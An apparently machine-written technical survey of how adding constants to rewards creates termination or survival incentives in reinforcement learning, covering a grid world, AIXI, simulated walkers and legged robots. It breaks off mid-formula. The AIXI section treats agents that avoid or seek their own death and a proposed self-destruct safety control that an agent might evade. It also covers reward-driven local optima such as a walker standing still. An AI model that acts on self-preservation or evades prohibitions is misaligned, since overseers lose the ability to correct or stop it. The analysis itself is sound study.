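# Reward shifts and termination incentives in episodic reinforcement learning

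## Returns, episode length and the effect of adding a constant

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a numerical signal. The designer of a task supplies a rule that turns events into rewards, such as −1 for every step inside a maze or +1 for a won game of chess, and a learning algorithm searches for the behaviour with the largest total. Doubling every reward doubles every total, so the best behaviour stays the same. Adding 3 to the reward at every step can change the best behaviour when episodes vary in length, because it adds more to the totals of longer episodes.

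Doubling every reward is safe. Adding 3 to every reward is safe if the agent cannot affect how long the task lasts, but can be ruinous otherwise. Other things equal, an agent that collects 3 extra points per step has a reason to take more steps.

### Rewards, returns and endings

At each discrete time step, the agent is in a *state*, a description of the situation complete enough that nothing earlier matters for what comes next. The agent picks an *action*, receives a reward and moves to a new state, which may be partly random. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving between states make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of such a task. One run through this process is a *trajectory*.

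A good policy maximises the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a run. Later rewards often count for less: a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. For a run of L steps,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(L−1)·r_(L−1)

and with γ = 1 this is the plain sum. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a sense of the sizes. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86 at the start, and one that arrives after 17 steps counts for 0.84, so discounting already puts a mild premium on speed. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from there on. An *optimal* policy is one that no other policy beats from any state.

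An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end. Often the end is a *terminal state*, such as the exit of the maze, after which the agent receives no more reward. The mathematics is easier if we replace the terminal state with an *absorbing state*, which leads only to itself and always gives zero reward. This leaves the returns unchanged, but the zero reward will be important below.

A time limit can also end an episode. In a *fixed-length episode*, the number of steps is the same whatever the agent does. In *truncation*, an outside time limit stops the run before the task itself has ended. Many training set-ups combine a terminal state with a time limit. BabyAI, a collection of small grid worlds with written instructions, ends an episode when the agent solves the task or reaches a maximum number of steps. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes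 this arrangement as standard practice. Some tasks, such as keeping a chemical plant at the right temperature, have no end, so a discount factor below 1 is used to keep the return finite.

Most tasks with a terminal state produce *variable-length episodes*, in which the number of steps depends on what the agent does. For example, an agent that dawdles in a maze has a longer episode. Language models are an extreme case because the model ends its own answer by producing an end marker. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the length of these episodes as emerging from the policy.

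### Adding a constant to an outcome, and to a step

The idea that adding a constant is harmless comes from utility theory, the study of rational choice between uncertain prospects. *9.1 Preferences and Utility*, part of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines an outcome as whatever the agent has preferences over. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function u. Any *positive affine transformation* of u, a·u + c with a positive, ranks all prospects in the same order, because it multiplies every prospect's expected utility by a and then adds c.

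In reinforcement learning, the outcome is the whole trajectory and its utility is the return G. Utility theory permits changing G to aG + c, which adds c once to every trajectory. But a designer who "adds a constant to the reward" normally adds c to the reward at each step, so a trajectory of 5 steps gains 5c and one of 100 steps gains 100c. Utility theory doesn't guarantee that this change leaves preferences between trajectories the same. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) makes the distinction between trajectory utility and step rewards explicit by showing that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms need one further axiom before a trajectory's utility can be written as a sum of step rewards.

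*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) includes a lemma identifying which changes to step rewards amount to an affine transformation of the whole return. These changes are scaling and a restricted form of potential-based shaping, in which the designer adds differences between numbers assigned to the states. Adding the same bonus to every step is generally neither of these.

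It is easy to confuse adding a constant to the utility of each outcome with adding one to the reward at each step. The abstract of *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues that founded the theory of shaping, mentions "the positive linear transformation familiar from utility theory" as one that preserves the optimal policy. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) states that adding a global constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and illustrates this with a two-armed bandit, where it is true because every episode has length one. An appendix to *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) has a similar lemma, whose proof sketch uses an equation with no terminal state, which is fine for a task that never ends. The claim can fail in a task such as a maze, where the length of an episode depends on the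 policy.

### The length identity

Replace every reward r by a·r + c, with a positive. The new return of an L-step trajectory is

(a·r₀ + c) + γ(a·r₁ + c) + … + γ^(L−1)·(a·r_(L−1) + c)

and collecting the terms in a and the terms in c gives

- new return = aG + cL, without discounting;
- new return = aG + c(1 − γ^L)/(1 − γ), with γ below 1.

The factor a can never change a ranking, so any change must come from the second term, the *reward shift* c multiplied by a count of the steps. With discounting, each step counts by its discounted weight, and we can call the total the "discounted length". At γ = 0.99, an episode of 5 steps has a discounted length of about 4.9, and one of 100 steps has a discounted length of about 63.4. For an episode of any length, it stays below 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here.

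A policy usually produces many different trajectories, so we average over them. If a policy's original expected return is J and its expected discounted length is D (or plain length, if γ = 1), its new expected return is aJ + cD.

### When the shift does no harm

If D is the same for every policy, the shift changes every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, state that a shift preserves the set of optimal policies if all possible trajectories from any given state have the same length, though that length may differ between states. A ten-step episode meets this condition because, for example, the agent has three steps left after the seventh, whatever it does.

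In a task that never ends, D is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the shift adds c/(1 − γ) to every value. The blog post *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* confirms this with the Bellman optimality equation, which sets the value of an action equal to the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. If the reward rises by c and every action value rises by c/(1 − γ), the right-hand side grows by c + γc/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ). The left-hand side grows by the same amount, so the equation still holds. Since every action gains the same value, the best action in each state doesn't change.

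Murphy also mentions reading discounting as an assumption that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. Under this reading, even the "endless" task has finite episodes. Their average length is 1/(1 − γ) steps, so c/(1 − γ) is c times the average length. The shift is still harmless, even though episodes are finite and vary in length, because the agent's actions don't affect the probability of stopping. A shift causes harm when the agent can influence episode length.

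"Harmless" here means only that the best policy stays the same. An algorithm that estimates values from samples may still find that policy more slowly when a large constant is added to every reward.

The proof fails when there are terminal states, because it requires every value to rise by c/(1 − γ). A terminal state gives zero reward forever, with or without the shift, so its value stays at zero while the others change. A positive c therefore makes terminating less attractive relative to continuing, and a negative c makes it more attractive.

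The proof still holds if c is also added at every step in the absorbing state, forever. Training programs don't usually do that, because they stop the episode at the goal. *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* shows the consequence in a small example where the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the designer subtracts 1 from every reward. If the absorbing state then gave −1 forever, the optimal policy would not change. Because the program ends the episode instead, the agent receives −1 only for the steps before the goal, which makes this a different reward function.

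In that example, the unintended effect is harmless. Reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, and the penalty per step adds to the incentive to arrive early that discounting already provided. If the designer had added 1 instead, an agent at the goal would get 2 for finishing, while an agent that never finished would get 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. The best policy for any γ above 0.5 would then be to avoid the goal.

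The usual reference on adding a constant to rewards is a pair of exercises in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (3.15 and 3.16 in the second edition). The first asks the reader to prove that adding a constant c to all rewards in a continuing task adds the same constant to the value of every state, which leaves the states' relative values unchanged under any policy. The second asks whether adding c to all rewards has any effect in an episodic task, such as running a maze, and asks for an example. Knox and colleagues give a very simple one, a grid world in which the agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal. If the reward per step is raised to +1, every optimal policy avoids the goal.

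### Some shift always changes the best policy

One might hope that such reversals need a specially awkward task. They do not. Take any two policies whose expected (discounted) lengths from the starting state differ. Let the longer have length D₁ and expected return J₁, and the shorter D₂ and J₂. After the transformation the longer policy is ahead exactly when

c > a(J₂ − J₁)/(D₁ − D₂).

The right-hand side is a finite number. However poor the longer policy was, a large enough c puts it in front, and a sufficiently negative c does the same for the shorter one. If a task has finitely many states and actions, it is enough to compare finitely many policies, so a large positive c selects a policy of the greatest length and a large negative c selects one of the least. When lengths differ, no policy is both. Whichever policy was best to begin with, some shift replaces it. (Without discounting the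 argument needs a cap on the length of episodes, since otherwise there may be no longest policy to select.)

The formula also shows that c matters only through the ratio c/a, and how much that ratio matters depends on the size of the original returns. A shift of 1 is negligible in a task with rewards in the thousands, but it can outweigh the original rewards if they are in the hundredths.

### A goal, an exit and a way to stall

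Suppose an agent has three options and rewards are not discounted. It can reach a goal worth 10, which takes 5 steps. It can quit, which takes 1 step and is worth 0. Or it can stall, walking in circles for no reward until the episode ends at a cap of 100 steps. The returns are 10, 0 and 0, so reaching the goal is best. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes the returns to 10 + 5c, c and 100c.

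| Shift c | Goal (5 steps) | Quit (1 step) | Stall (100 steps) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −5 | −3 | −300 | Quit |
| −1 | 5 | −1 | −100 | Goal |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Goal |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 0.1 | 10 | Goal |
| 0.2 | 11 | 0.2 | 20 | Stall |
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 100 | Stall |

Quitting gives a higher return than reaching the goal when c > 10 + 5c, that is, c < −2.5. Stalling gives a higher return than reaching the goal when 100c > 10 + 5c, that is, c > 10/95, or about 0.105. The safe range therefore extends much further below zero than above it. Quitting saves only 4 steps compared with reaching the goal, so it becomes worthwhile only with a large penalty per step. Stalling adds 95 steps, so a bonus per step of about one per cent of the goal reward is enough.

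That upper limit depends on the cap, which designers often choose for convenience. With a cap of 1,000 steps, the upper limit falls to 10/995, or about 0.01. Without a cap or discounting, any positive shift makes stalling best. Discounting gives some protection because it bounds the return from endless stalling. If there is no cap and the 10 arrives on the fifth step, the upper limit is 10(1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.101 at γ = 0.99. It shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1.

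If every episode instead lasts 100 steps, an agent that reaches the goal or quits early waits in an idle state for the remaining steps and still receives c on each one. The three returns become 10 + 100c, 100c and 100c, so reaching the goal is best for every c. A *terminal correction* has the same effect without the waiting, by adding one extra reward on the last step to compensate for the difference in episode length.

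### Termination incentives, survival incentives and misspecification

Negative per-step rewards create a *termination incentive*, a reason to end the episode early, and positive ones create a *survival incentive*, a reason to prolong it. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) states the rule this way, using the sign of the rewards on non-terminal steps. In work on imitation learning, where the agent learns from demonstrations, the two incentives are called termination bias and survival bias, for instance in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020).

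*DERAIL* (2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks, includes one that isolates the incentives to prolong and to end an episode. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state, which ends the episode. It has nothing to learn except how to stay and how to leave. One version of the task pays +1 on every step and the other pays −1. Shifting the rewards by −2 turns the first version into the second and changes the best policy from never leaving to leaving at once.

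These incentives can also arise without an added constant, if the original reward function is negative on most steps. A single positive reward at the end doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to stop, because the agent compares the whole expected return from continuing with the return from stopping. In the first row of the table, the last step to the goal gives a reward of +7, but quitting is still better because the rewards for the four steps before it total −12.

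An incentive of either kind can also be what the designer wants. Sutton and Barto describe −1 per step as a common reward for a maze because it encourages a quick escape. *Reward Learning with Trees* deliberately uses negative rewards in its Land task because the end of an episode there generally means success. *Reward misspecification*, a mismatch between the reward function used in training and what its designer wants done, therefore cannot be identified from the reward function alone. A reward of −1 per step suits a maze where the episode ends only at the exit. If the maze also has a pit near the entrance, and falling in ends the episode with no extra penalty, the same reward makes it best for the agent to jump in.

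## Perfect planners: a 4×3 grid world and the universal agent AIXI

The maze with a pit near the entrance closely resembles a standard teaching example. *Making Complex Decisions*, chapter 17 of the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, describes a small grid with a good exit and a bad one, and gives the best policy for different rewards per step. The agent knows the layout, the rewards and the probabilities of each move's outcomes, and it plans perfectly, so poor learning cannot explain its behavior.

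### Two exits and unreliable moves

The grid has four columns and three rows.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | exit, +1 |
| Row 2 | | wall | | exit, −1 |
| Row 1 | start | | | |

Coordinates give the column first, so the good exit is (4,3) and the bad exit is (4,2). Entering either one ends the episode. The agent receives the same reward R for each step it spends in any other square, and the chapter usually sets R to −0.04. Without discounting, an episode with L steps outside the exits has a return of LR + 1 if it ends at the good exit and LR − 1 if it ends at the bad one. Raising R by c therefore adds cL to the return, as in the length identity.

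Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 0.1. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. The obvious plan, up twice and then right three times, reaches the good exit with probability only about 0.33, so the agent needs a policy that also covers the squares it may slip into.

The thresholds below are the third edition's figures. Other editions may print different ones.

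| Reward per step, R | Best policy |
|---|---|
| below −1.6284 | Go straight to the nearest exit, even the bad one |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the good exit and risk falling into the bad one |
| −0.04 | Go the long way round from (3,1) to stay clear of the bad exit |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of entering the bad exit, however long that takes |
| above 0 | Avoid both exits for ever |

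Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges, and the chapter leaves them as an exercise.

The rush to the bad exit is easiest to understand from (3,2), the square beside it. If moves never slipped, leaving by the bad exit would return R − 1 and going round to the good exit would return 2R + 1, so the bad exit would be better for R below −2. With slips, the trip to the good exit takes longer on average and sometimes fails, so a smaller penalty is enough to make the bad exit better. Solving the value equations by hand puts the break-even point near −1.65, slightly below the printed figure. From the start, the bad exit is four moves away and the good one five. In lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, arrows showing the resulting policy lead from the start along its own row to the fourth column and then into the −1.

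At milder penalties the agent weighs time against risk. From (3,1) it can go up, past the bad exit, or left and round the wall. Hahsler, in *MDP*, a notebook of worked code, computed the value of each action at R = −0.04 and got 0.651 for left and 0.633 for up. Left is slightly better, but a somewhat heavier step penalty makes up the better choice. When R is just below zero, each step loses so little reward that the agent at (3,2) walks left into the wall on purpose. Only a slip can then move it, which takes five steps on average, and slips from a leftward move go up or down, never into the bad exit.

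When the per-step reward R is above zero, the agent can collect an unlimited total by staying inside, so it avoids both exits. Starting from R = −0.04, adding more than 0.04 per step is therefore enough to stop the agent from ever finishing. A reward shift has to subtract about 1.59 per step before the agent runs to the nearest exit regardless of that exit's value.

Hahsler's notebook also quotes a version of the example that attaches rewards to moves instead of squares. Entering an exit gives a reward of +1 or −1, and every other move gives −0.04. This removes one step penalty from every episode that finishes. The value of the start square is 0.745 in the notebook, 0.04 higher than the chapter's 0.705, and the best policy is the same. Adding 0.04 at each step would instead raise R to zero, the threshold above which the agent never leaves.

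### Discounting puts a ceiling on endless penalties

The chapter calls a policy *proper* if it is guaranteed to reach a terminal state. The policies for negative R in the table are proper, but the one for positive R is improper. Its infinite return can make the standard planning algorithms fail, which is one reason to use discounting.

The discounted length of an endless episode is 1/(1 − γ), so a penalty c at every step adds up to only |c|/(1 − γ). If leaving carries a one-off penalty larger than this total, never leaving is better. Without discounting, any steady penalty would eventually outweigh any one-off penalty for leaving.

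To see when a discounting agent leaves, suppose it receives c for n steps and then enters a terminal state worth C. Its return is

c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿC = c/(1 − γ) + γⁿ·[C − c/(1 − γ)].

The waiting time n appears only in the last term. If C is above c/(1 − γ), the bracket is positive and the agent should leave at once, but if C is below it, every extra step of delay improves the return and the agent should never leave. Suppose the grid's only exit were the bad one, with a reward of −1, and R were still −0.04. An undiscounted agent would take the exit, because 26 steps of walking already bring the return below −1. At γ = 0.9, walking for ever gives a return of −0.4, so the agent would never exit. The two choices are equally good at γ = 0.96.

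*Analyzing and Bridging the Gap Between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem with this threshold for tasks without randomness in which every step before the end gives the same reward c. If c is negative and the terminal state is worth more than c/(1 − γ), the best discounted policy also has the best undiscounted total. If the terminal state is worth less, the best discounted policy has the worst total. For positive rewards, the inequalities are reversed. In these tasks a terminal value of zero always gives the best total, so without randomness the two objectives can conflict only if the terminal value is nonzero or the rewards vary.

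Their example has three states and varying rewards. In s₁ the agent can stay or move to s₂, and it receives −1 either way. In s₂ it can finish, also with a reward of −1, or return to s₁ and receive γ. A round trip from s₂ gives γ on the first step and −1 on the second, which is discounted to −γ, so the trip is worth exactly zero. Since finishing is worth −1, the discounting agent circles forever. Without discounting, each round trip loses 1 − γ, so the total return from circling forever is minus infinity.

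Yin and colleagues correctly point out that γ can be arbitrarily close to 1, but the reward for going back is itself γ, so changing the discount factor also changes the task. If we fix that reward at 0.9, circling from s₂ is worth (0.9 − γ)/(1 − γ²), and finishing is better when γ is above about 0.966. The example shows that no single discount factor is safe for every task, but it doesn't show a task in which every discount factor fails.

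They fix this by changing the terminal state's value from zero to 2/γ. Finishing from s₂ then gives a return of −1 + γ·(2/γ) = 1, which is better than the zero from circling.

The ceiling limits survival incentives in the same way. In a random ten-state task, Yin and colleagues gave learning agents a small positive reward for staying in play and about 20 for entering the terminal state. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.15 per step forever is worth only 15, so the discounted optimum is to take the 20. With a terminal value of zero, three common learning algorithms did roughly that, ending their episodes within 25 steps with a total reward of about 20. When the researchers gave the terminal state a large negative value, the agents lasted to the 500-step cap and collected about 70, averaged over five runs.

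### AIXI and its missing probability

Unlike the grid agent, AIXI, a theoretical model of general intelligence that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has no map of its environment. It considers every environment that a computer program could, in a suitable sense, generate. It gives simpler environments more weight and revises the weights by Bayes's rule as evidence comes in. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under the resulting mixture, and the environment returns a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is defined precisely enough to prove theorems about it.

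Some of the programs in AIXI's collection stop producing output, and no algorithm can find and discard them all. AIXI therefore works with *semimeasures*, which are like probability distributions except that the probabilities may add up to less than 1. If an environment model gives probability 0.6 to one percept after some action, 0.3 to another, and 0 to all others, the missing 0.1 is the *semimeasure loss*.

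In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this loss as the probability that the agent dies. An agent of this kind is a rule for choosing an action after each percept. If no percept arrives, the rule has no input and the interaction stops.

Their Theorem 5 shows that this kind of death has a value of zero. Any environment with missing probability can be converted into a second one by adding a "death" percept, which has a reward of zero and repeats for ever once it has appeared. The new percept gets exactly the missing probability and the others keep theirs, so the probabilities add up to 1. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because the new terms in the expected return are all multiplied by zero. An agent with missing probability in its model therefore behaves as if death were an absorbing state with zero reward,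 although nobody specified that reward.

### Avoiding death in one reward range and seeking it in another

Martin and colleagues first study AIμ, a version of AIXI that knows its true environment μ from the start. They assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent has no interesting decision to make.

Theorem 7 concerns rewards that are never negative, such as rewards between 0 and 1. An action that brings certain, immediate death has a value of zero. Some other action has a non-zero value, which must be positive, so AIμ doesn't take the fatal action.

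In Theorem 8, rewards are negative, so staying alive has a negative value whatever the agent does. Certain death still has a value of zero, so AIμ takes a fatal action if one is available. The paper summarises this as the result of moving the rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], but the proof requires every reward to be strictly below zero, because an agent that could collect exactly zero for ever would be indifferent between that and dying.

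The reversal comes from shifting the rewards for living while the reward for death stays at zero. Martin and colleagues call it surprising, because a positive affine transformation is harmless when the environment model is a proper probability distribution. But their Theorem 5 shows that the reversal can occur without missing probability. The second environment, which includes a death percept, is a proper distribution, and the agent behaves the same way there.

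The two theorems cover only certain and immediate death, which is why only the sign of the rewards matters. When death is possible but not certain, a shift can change the best action without making any reward negative. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1, and the risky one gives 2 but has a one-half chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1, and always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3.

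Adding c to both rewards makes the safe policy worth 1 + c and the risky one (2 + c)/3, so the risky policy is better for any c below −1/2. With c = −0.6, the rewards are still positive, at 0.4 and 1.4, but the safe policy is worth 0.4 and the risky one about 0.47. Living is still better than dying, but no longer by enough to justify giving up the larger reward.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reward range could serve as a safety control. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it could, instead of improving itself further, and its designers wouldn't have to specify a prohibition that it might evade. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous. Its usefulness is also doubtful, because by Theorem 8 AIμ takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. The designers would get useful work out of it only while it had no way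 to end the episode, and during that time it would also have an incentive to look for one.

### What a learning agent comes to believe about its death

AIXI doesn't know its true environment, so it estimates the risk of death as the probability missing from its mixture. If the true environment is computable and contains no risk of death, this estimate converges to zero (Theorem 9).

Surviving in a risky environment misleads the agent about the risk. Theorem 10 compares the true environment with a safe copy, in which the probabilities of all percepts are scaled up until they add to 1. Whenever the agent survives a risky step, the odds shift towards the safe copy, because it assigned a higher probability to the percept the agent received. If the true risk is 10 per cent at every step, each survival multiplies the odds on the true environment by 0.9. After 50 steps, an agent that began with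 even odds puts them at about 1 to 194. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the true environment, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues describe this as an observation selection effect.

Theorem 11 shows that AIXI's estimated risk of death for the actions it actually takes goes to zero in the limit, even if the true risk does not. The theorem applies to histories in which the agent keeps living, which may be very rare in a dangerous environment.

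AIXI can still consider untried actions deadly. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can either take a safe action or jump off a cliff. With positive rewards it never jumps. Everything it experiences is consistent with both the safe copy and the true environment, so it gains no evidence against the danger of the cliff. It becomes confident that it will go on living, but it doesn't conclude that nothing could kill it.

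This matters for the effect of reward shifts because Theorems 7 and 8 assume an agent that knows which actions are fatal. The sign of the rewards determines whether AIXI tries to survive or to die, but its experience may leave it badly wrong about how to do so. With positive rewards, an AIXI that has survived many risky steps will underrate the risk and may take more of it. With negative rewards, each failed attempt to die lowers its estimate that the same attempt would work next time.

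### Giving death its own reward, or treating it as unknown

A designer can avoid the implicit zero by adding an explicit death state with its own reward, r_d. Suppose the living rewards lie between 0 and 1 and r_d is 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward, including r_d, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as it does for any absorbing state whose reward is also shifted. Subtracting 1 from only the living rewards gives the result in Theorem 8. Some imitation learning methods estimate the rewards of absorbing states from data.

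The explicit death state works only if it accounts for every way of dying. Martin and colleagues note that an environment with a death state may also have missing probability. That missing probability is still valued at zero, so a reward shift changes how it compares with everything else.

Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability should be interpreted as a chance of death, since they know of no strong argument that it tends to match the real chance. A program that stops making predictions may just provide no further information about what comes next. They propose treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about how the history continues. The semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, each of which divides the missing probability differently among possible continuations.

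To get a single value out of this set, they use the *Choquet integral*, which here equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives. In effect, this assigns all the missing probability to the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, and the result equals the standard value. In general the two differ. In the perilous environment the possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 forever. This raises the risky policy's value by 2/3 to 4/3, above the safe policy's value of 1. An agent that assumes the worst continuation is therefore more willing to take the risk here than one that treats the missing probability as death, because even the worst continuation has a higher value than death.

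This way of valuing missing probability also prevents reward shifts from changing how the agent ranks policies. Every distribution in the set describes histories that never end, so a shift moves each expected value, and therefore the lowest, by the same amount. In the perilous environment, subtracting 1 from both rewards lowers the values of the two policies from 1 and 4/3 to 0 and 1/3. With rewards between −1 and 0, missing probability counts as a reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible outcome, so the agent no longer has a reason to seek it.

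Wyeth and Hutter also show that, under suitable conditions, a program can approximate their valuation from below with ever better estimates, which is not generally possible for the standard value when rewards can be negative. But they call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. They mention normalisation as an alternative, in which the agent rescales its predictions at every step so that they add up to 1. A reward shift would also be harmless under that rule, since no history would ever end, but the agent would assign zero probability to its own death.

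## Hand-written rewards: survival bonuses and step penalties in robots and driving

Designers of robots and driving agents usually write the reward as a weighted sum of terms, such as a bonus for speed, a penalty for effort and a penalty for collisions. Whether the agent gains by ending the episode depends on the sign of this sum, which depends on how well the agent currently behaves. An untrained agent may lose reward on every step of a task in which a well-trained one gains it. These agents also learn by trial and error, unlike the perfect planner in the grid, so training can produce a bad policy even when the optimal policy under the reward function is the intended one.

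### Simulated walkers that stand still

Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid are standard test tasks in OpenAI Gym. The agent controls a simulated body with one leg in Hopper, two legs in Walker2d and a full human frame in Humanoid. At each step it receives a reward for forward velocity, minus a penalty for joint effort, plus a constant bonus for not having fallen. The bonus is 1 in Hopper and Walker2d and 5 in Humanoid. An episode ends after 1,000 steps or when the torso drops too low. In Hopper and Walker2d, it also ends when the torso leans too far.

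Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) point out in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that a Humanoid that stands still for all 1,000 steps collects 5,000 in survival bonuses, less a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. If it falls forward at the end, it gets slightly more than 5,000. Other researchers had counted the task as learned at a return of 2,500 or 5,280. Standing still easily passes the first threshold and comes within about 5 per cent of the second, so Mania and colleagues used 6,000 instead.

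A Humanoid that walks for 1,000 steps gets the same 5,000 bonus as one that stands still, plus the reward for velocity, and the best policies in their experiments averaged over 11,500. The bonus is the same for all policies that never fall, so it matters only when we compare them with policies that do. Suppose a Humanoid early in training lunges forward and falls after 50 steps. It gets 250 from the bonus, and would need another 95 per step from forward motion to match the 5,000 for standing. An algorithm that improves a policy by small changes will therefore move away from lunging, although learning to walk probably requires some lunging and falling. This makes standing still a *local optimum*, better than every similar policy but worse than some very different one.

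The method that Mania and colleagues tested adds small random changes to the policy's parameters, runs an episode with each change and with its opposite, and moves the parameters towards the changes that gave higher returns. With the survival bonus, it found policies that stood still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonus during training, but evaluated the finished policies with the default rewards.

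For Humanoid, this is a reward shift of −5. Standing still now has a slightly negative return because the effort cost remains, so falling over at once is better than standing. The shift is still safe because walking has a positive reward on most steps without the bonus. In a task where even competent behaviour has a negative total reward, the same shift would make falling the best option.

Mania and colleagues guess that Gym's designers added the bonus to help policies that choose their actions partly at random. Random actions keep the body moving, so these policies are less likely to settle into standing still. If they are right, a bonus that helps one kind of algorithm can leave another stuck standing still. (In a related case from imitation learning, the positive output of an untrained discriminator keeps Hopper upright.) Removing the bonus still left some local optima. Across 100 random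 seeds, some Humanoids learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or swirl. Training succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time on Walker2d, against about 70 per cent on the other tasks.

The DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated bodies, avoids the problem by running its walking tasks for a fixed number of steps, normally 1,000, even if the body falls. A fallen walker collects little reward unless it learns to get up. Fixed-length episodes take more computing time, because an untrained walker spends most of each one on the ground.

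### Penalties, clipping and timid robots

Reward functions for real legged robots need more terms than those for simulated ones, because a gait that works in simulation can break a real motor. For four-legged robots, they often have a dozen terms, including penalties for high torque, jerky movement and knee collisions. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) made it practical to train such a robot by simulating thousands of copies at once, and many later projects follow its set-up.

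Early in training, the penalties can easily exceed the rewards. Suppose a flailing robot gets 0.3 per step for roughly following its commanded velocity and loses 0.5 in penalties. At γ = 0.99, staying up forever at −0.2 per step gives a return of −20, while falling at once gives about zero. A robot that could soon learn to walk well would do better to stay up, but the learning algorithm estimates the value of staying up from the rewards the current policy gets, so the robot may learn to fall before it learns to walk.

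One repair is to set the total reward to zero at any step where it would be negative. LeggedGym-Ex, a training framework built on the widely used legged_gym code, does this by default through an option called only_positive_rewards. With no negative rewards left, ending the episode can never improve the return.

But the clip also discards information. If tracking earns 0.3, penalties of 0.4 and 4 both give a reward of zero, so the agent has no immediate reason to prefer the gentler movement. If the unclipped total is negative at every step, the robot also loses no reward by falling, because continuing and ending the episode are both worth zero. To learn anything, it has to happen on behaviour good enough to make the total positive.

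Clipping negative rewards to zero can also change the best policy in a fixed-length episode, which a reward shift cannot do. For example, a robot that lunges and then recovers might earn +2 and −2, while one that walks steadily earns +0.5 on each of the two steps. The steady walker has the higher total, 1 against 0, but clipping raises the lunging robot's total to 2 because its −2 becomes 0.

*Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026), which trains a robot to back away when the ground collapses, clips the reward at each step to between −50 and 50. This guards against extreme values but still allows negative totals, so it leaves the termination incentive in place. The same reward function multiplies the sum of its terms by the length of a control step, 0.02 seconds. This is a sensible precaution for any reward given at every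 step, because without it, doubling the number of steps per second would double the total survival bonuses and step penalties over the same period, relative to one-off rewards.

Recent robot papers also report the opposite problem, caused by positive rewards. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), robots trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. The reward for following the commanded velocity was an exponential function of the error, which is always above zero, so a robot continued to earn some reward while standing still. Suppose standing still gives 40 per cent of the full reward and a failed crossing ends the episode almost at once. Crossing is then worthwhile only if the chance of falling is below 60 per cent, and early in training it is much higher.

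A common remedy is to add a reward for getting closer to a goal position, but the robot in *Light-Loco-Parkour* cannot measure how far it has travelled. *Light-Loco-Parkour* adds a velocity term to the tracking reward and softens the termination rule. When the body tilts more than 63° from upright, the episode ends with probability 0.01 per step. This gives the robot about a hundred steps on average to recover, so it no longer loses all its future reward as soon as it stumbles.

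### Using termination as the penalty

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, turn the survival incentive into a tool. CaT stands for "Constraints as Terminations". Instead of subtracting a penalty when the robot exceeds a limit, such as a torque of 3 newton-metres, the method gives the violation a probability δ of ending the stream of rewards. It calculates δ in three steps:

- divide the size of each violation by a running estimate of the largest recent one, with the result limited to between 0 and 1;
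- multiply by a cap for that constraint, which is 1 for hard limits such as knee collisions and rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for softer ones;
- take the largest result over all constraints.

The agent then maximises the expected value of

Σₜ [ γ(1 − δ₀) · γ(1 − δ₁) · … · γ(1 − δₜ) ] · rₜ

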